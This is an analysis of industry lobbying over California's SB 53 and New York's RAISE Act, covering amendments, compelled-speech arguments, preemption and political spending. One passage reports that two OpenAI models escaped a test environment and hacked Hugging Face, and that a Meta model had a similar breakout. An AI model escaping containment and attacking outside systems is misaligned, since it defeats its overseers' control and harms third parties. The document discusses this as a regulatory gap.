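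The July 8 text already took account of risk as well as computing power. A developer above the computing threshold could leave a model out of its safety plan by explaining why the model posed no material catastrophic risk. The coalition objected that this "inappropriately places the burden on developers". But the developer knows the most about its own model, so it is hard to see who else could have carried the burden.

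In September the coalition wrote that SB 53 applied to models above its computing-power threshold "only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. That was wrong, because smaller developers above the threshold still had to report incidents, publish basic information and follow the whistleblower rules. The bill did leave out models trained with less computing power, whoever made them, and some of those could be dangerous. Large companies would have gained commercially from a law that put smaller rivals under the same duties, though the letters don't show that this was the motive.

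### The groups that opposed the bill outright

Chamber of Progress made similar arguments but was less careful about the text. A section of its letter criticized SB 53's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The July 8 text had no cost threshold and covered developers that had used more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 had contained a $100 million cost threshold, so the complaint may have been left over from the fight over that bill or from an older draft of SB 53. The committee's new $100 million threshold applied to a company's revenue, not its compute costs.

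Chamber of Progress also put "materially likely" in quotation marks when describing the definition of catastrophic risk, but the definition's wording was a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group said the standard lacked objective thresholds, although it included those numbers. Its objection that a model's "evasion of human control" was hard to define was more justified.

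Chamber of Progress's warning that the bill would burden startups had some basis in July, because the text had no revenue threshold. A startup that raised the money to train a very large model would have had the same duties as Google. The committee's amendments dealt with this a few days later, but Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill in September and, according to Lima-Strong, urged Newsom to veto it. So did CCIA, even though it had signed the coalition's more conciliatory letters.

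The list of outright opponents grew as the bill became weaker. In July it contained only Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. By September a business software association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation had joined them. Timing may partly explain the growth, since the July hearing took place eight days after Wiener added the disclosure rules. NetChoice, which had signed a joint letter against SB 1047, was on neither list.

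### Google went quiet and Meta called the law a positive step

Google and Meta both wrote to lawmakers against SB 1047, but neither was among the registered supporters or opponents of SB 53 in July or September. Anthropic registered its support.

After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step" towards balanced AI regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. This was a clear change from 2024, when Meta complained of unrealistic obligations on open models. SB 53 dealt with much of that complaint, because it doesn't stop Meta from releasing a model's weights or require it to be able to shut a model down.

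But a company risks very little by praising a law after the governor has signed it, and Meta had not publicly championed the bill while lawmakers were debating it. The statement is good evidence that Meta could accept SB 53, but weak evidence that Meta wanted it.

Google appears to have made no public statement for or against SB 53. It already did some of what the bill required. Anthropic listed Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, among the developers with approaches similar to Anthropic's published safety policy. The committee's staff also cited a Google document disclosing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google might have stayed silent because it had less to fear from a duty to publish such findings when it already did so. It might also have been content to leave the argument to the associations.

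Public silence doesn't rule out private lobbying. The trade publication GovTech described a "massive outpouring of late-session lobbying dollars" around the bill, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened it. We can't infer what a company requested from its spending alone, because a developer might pay lobbyists to kill a bill or to improve one it expects to pass.

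### After the law was signed

CalChamber's last recorded position on SB 53, in the September 11 analysis, was "oppose unless amended". KQED still counted CalChamber and TechNet among the bill's opponents on the day Newsom signed it. It is unclear whether CalChamber asked for a veto, as it had with SB 1047.

The associations' public reactions were mild. Ahmad Thomas, head of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, promised to keep working with lawmakers so that new laws would not "impose undue burdens" on innovative companies. Two weeks later, CCIA (2025) wrote that it remained concerned about the combined effect of SB 53 and another technology law, but by then it was focusing on two other bills that it still hoped Newsom would veto.

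The associations appear to have said little publicly about SB 53 since it took effect in January 2026. The most notable request to change it came from OpenAI, which wanted it to be stricter. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without triggering the law's reporting rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin described OpenAI as the first major AI company to seek changes to the law, which suggests that Google and Meta had not publicly done so. Meta had disclosed a similar breakout by one of its own models.

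Narrowing the bill in 2025 may have helped create this gap. The July version treated a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident if it caused death, injury or damage to property. The committee's amendments defined property to include intangible property, so a break-in that damaged another company's data might have qualified. The September version removed property damage from that clause, leaving only death and bodily injury. The coalition had asked in July for narrower incident definitions but had not proposed this cut.

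## Why did they fight the RAISE Act, and did a patchwork of state laws follow?

Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and CCIA were fighting New York's RAISE Act two months before Wiener turned SB 53 into a disclosure bill. On May 12, 2025, they and five other organisations sent legislative leaders in Albany a joint letter, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Much of it repeated the case against SB 1047, including a comparison with car makers. The newer argument was against duties that apply before a company releases a model.

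### Duties before release

The signatories called the bill a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". They argued that developers make progress by testing and refining models quickly, so reviews before each release would slow all of them down and hurt new companies most. They also warned that technical progress could make a checklist written into law obsolete.

Their main example was a yearly independent audit, which an earlier New York State Senate version of the bill did require. But a yearly audit wouldn't delay a release, and a company could release several models between audits. The signatories also wrote that the bill might require "affirmative approval" before a release. That version gave no official the power to approve a model. The developer would choose its own tests and judge the risk itself, subject to later court action.

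A company that already tested its models thoroughly would have lost little time, while one that relied on its first users to find problems would have had to change its habits. Releasing early and fixing later works well for most software because most mistakes do little harm, but the RAISE Act dealt with catastrophes, which an update can't undo.

The signatories mentioned New York's 2,000 AI startups, but the bill's spending threshold exempted nearly all of them. They also complained that the bill tied fines to a company's computing budget and headcount. In the version with the audit clause, the main fines had fixed caps, so the complaint may have been based on an older draft.

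By the time the legislature passed the bill in June, lawmakers had removed the audit. (The law firm Cooley lists it among the things that the 2026 amendments dropped, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly puts the removal earlier.) Lawmakers had also narrowed the rule on harm done by other people. Under the earlier version, such harm could count against a developer that had made it "substantially easier or more likely". Under the text the New York State Senate passed, it could count only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

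The groups asking for a veto took little account of the bill's new wording. On June 17, NetChoice objected to liability for "unforeseen, creative misuses", although the new wording excluded it. The same day, CCIA (2025) said the bill would "ban standard safeguards" that protect open AI research. This seems to refer to a clause that would have voided contracts shifting a developer's liability to its users, but lawmakers had already deleted that clause.

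Chamber of Progress also wrote to Governor Hochul that the bill "lacks a clear policy rationale" and any demonstrated urgency, according to Transformer. Bores, the bill's sponsor, had argued that companies were releasing models without the public safety reports they had promised the White House in 2023, and that a legal minimum would stop them from weakening those promises under commercial pressure. That was a rationale, though Chamber of Progress could still doubt that the bill would make anyone safer.

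### Can a state make a company describe its risks?

In NetChoice's *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued that the RAISE Act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, an argument that was not in the May letter.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Businesses get less protection when the required speech is plainly factual, so a city can make a restaurant post calorie counts. A law that makes a company publish an opinion is much harder to defend, especially if the company doesn't hold that opinion.

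Hedger relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, which covers California and other western states. The case concerned a California children's online safety law that required companies to write reports on how their products might harm children and to plan how to reduce the risks. California argued that requiring the reports did not regulate speech. The court disagreed, because a company can't write such a report without giving an opinion about what might harm a child, and it left the requirement blocked while the case continued.

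Hedger then applied the ruling to New York. The RAISE Act made developers publish a framework describing "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". To write one, a company must judge what harm its model could do and which protections are reasonable. A company that regards AI-assisted pathogens as science fiction would have to publish a document that treats them as a real danger. If a court accepted this as compelled opinion, it would probably apply strict scrutiny. Few laws survive that test, which requires a state to show that it had a compelling aim and no less restrictive way to achieve it.

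New York can reasonably reply that a framework consists largely of facts. "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release" is a true or false statement about a company's own conduct. Lawmakers seem to have had this in mind when they amended the law in 2026. In the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" and noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The children's law also pushed companies to judge which lawful content was bad for children, and the court worried that this made them the state's censors. Requiring a company to describe how it protects its model weights from theft doesn't raise that concern.

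The reply is weaker for another part of the amended law, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. How much a model would help somebody build a weapon is partly a judgement, and lawmakers can't make it a fact by calling it objective. If a court struck down any part of the law, it would probably start with this requirement.

Ninth Circuit rulings bind federal courts in California, where SB 53 requires nearly identical summaries, but not in New York. NetChoice's argument is therefore a bigger threat to SB 53 than to the New York law Hedger was writing about.

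### Where TechNet, Google and Meta stood

TechNet, Google and Meta did not sign the May letter, and it is unclear whether any of them took a formal position on either version of the RAISE Act. The AI Alliance, an open-source group that Meta and IBM launched in 2023, opposed the bill because of liability for downstream uses and its use of computing power as a threshold. Meta raised similar objections to SB 1047, but the Alliance has many members, so its position is only weak evidence of Meta's.

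Google and Meta may have made their case in private. Bores told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies a draft about a year earlier and another in December 2024, and that some, which he didn't name, had offered "very substantive engagement". He accused Californian venture capital groups of refusing to suggest edits and then spending money to kill the bill. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

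### What Hochul changed

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that lawmakers adopt the amendments they had agreed to, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In her signing memo, she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). NetChoice had made much the same complaint in June.

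The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and the separate duty to put safeguards in place beforehand. Large developers must instead write, publish and follow a framework, as in California. The maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most duties now depend on a developer's revenue instead of its training costs. Developers must also report fewer kinds of incidents, mostly those that have already hurt someone, as in SB 53.

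The associations thus got much of what they wanted on duties before release, vague standards and penalties. If anything, the compelled-speech objection applies more strongly to the amended law, which adds a public transparency report for each new model.

Other changes also made the law stricter. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50. Large developers must register with the state, pay towards the cost of regulating them, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including reporting requirements.

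Hochul's memo also covered models that someone else has modified. According to the extract in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with such a model would be able to describe the limits of its knowledge. CalChamber's coalition had raised a similar problem with SB 53. The reporting section of the amended RAISE Act has no provision for describing those limits, though it lets a developer correct its report later.

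Tech:NYC, an association of New York technology companies, welcomed the deal on the day Hochul signed, calling alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025). It is unclear what Chamber of Progress and NetChoice thought of the amended version.

### Waiting for federal rules

"Patchwork" is the associations' word for state laws that differ from one another and from federal policy. CalChamber had already made this complaint in its first letter against SB 1047, in March 2024, which TechNet and CCIA also signed. The coalition wanted California to let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first. At the time, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of potentially dangerous models to notify the federal government when training them and to share their safety test results, and NIST was writing guidelines on testing.

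The main weakness of relying on an executive order is that the next president can cancel it in a day. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, so a state that had taken the coalition's advice would have been deferring to reporting duties that no longer existed.

The associations kept making the argument after they could no longer cite the order. In June 2025, Hedger warned Hochul of a "fractured and potentially contradictory web of state laws" and asked her to encourage a federal approach instead. New York had no federal law on frontier safety to duplicate. The House had just passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal safety rules. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that ban.

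The bill's sponsors agreed that a national standard would be better than a state one, but Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists".

### One compliance programme or two?

New York's amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after California's.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds; only models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research and a state-backed research consortium |
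| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; also $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no broad power to make rules; attorney general enforces | Office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can make rules; attorney general enforces the main duties |
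| Registration and fees | None | Registration at least every two years; fees fund the regulator |
| Whistleblowers | Special protections | None in the Act |

A large developer could write one safety framework for both states, because New York copied California's list of ten topics and its definition of catastrophic risk. It could publish one transparency report for each model and send the same summaries of internal risks to both regulators. If it reported every incident within 72 hours, it would also meet California's 15-day deadline. Cooley's lawyers also thought a combined approach was feasible.

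The company would still have to register and pay fees in New York, and to run an anonymous reporting channel for staff under California's law. These are extra tasks, but neither law forbids anything that the other requires.

A more reasonable version of the complaint is that the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. CalChamber's coalition thought even 15 days might be too short to establish the facts of an incident, and companies will now have to meet a 72-hour deadline. The May letter's signatories feared that New York would become a "de facto national regulator". The law covers only models operating in New York, but that doesn't help much, because a company that sells a chatbot nationwide is unlikely to want to leave New York out.

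An association could also reply that the two laws match because its warnings worked. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act had its own thresholds, definitions and ban on releases, and differed much more from SB 53 until Hochul brought it into line. That is a fair point, and the laws may still diverge if New York's regulator uses its power to add requirements. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). But AEI describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. So far, states have mostly copied one another on frontier safety.

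### Preemption, with or without a federal standard

Preemption means a higher level of government overrides a lower one's law. The patchwork argument is a good reason to replace several state standards with one national standard, but not to remove them without a replacement.

In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's lawyers thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and both laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. No one appears to have sued over either law so far. Six months after Trump's warning, states were regulating AI more, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported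 that New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act in November 2026.

Congress has considered combining preemption of state laws with a federal standard. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft included audits twice a year, which neither California nor New York requires. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

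Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September, but had published no text by the middle of the month. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would override state AI laws, give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe releases. That is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, and it goes further than SB 1047 in one respect, because SB 1047 gave no official the power to block a release in advance.

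Neither proposal had become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

It is unclear whether Google, Meta or the associations support either proposal. Their positions would suggest what they object to most, since a company that mainly dislikes inconsistent rules should be willing to accept a strict national one, while one that mainly dislikes strict rules would prefer the states' version.

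Meta did accept a voluntary arrangement in September 2026, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and other technology leaders signed a White House accord that set out AI safeguards and asked companies to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it cannot be enforced in court.

### Money in state elections

Meta also put $65 million into four super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The money went towards electing politicians friendly to AI, particularly in states considering AI laws or limits on data centres. About $20 million went to a group focused on California. The committees later refunded $25 million, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which relayed a *New York Times* report. Meta described the refunds as "adjustments" and would not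 explain them.

Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups active in California's 2026 legislative races, according to Johnson and Kimelman's (2026) analysis of campaign filings in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*. Other super PACs, backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them, according to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

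Google's and Meta's spending is poor evidence of their views on frontier safety, because California's legislature was also considering half a dozen bills on data centres, which matter a great deal to both companies.
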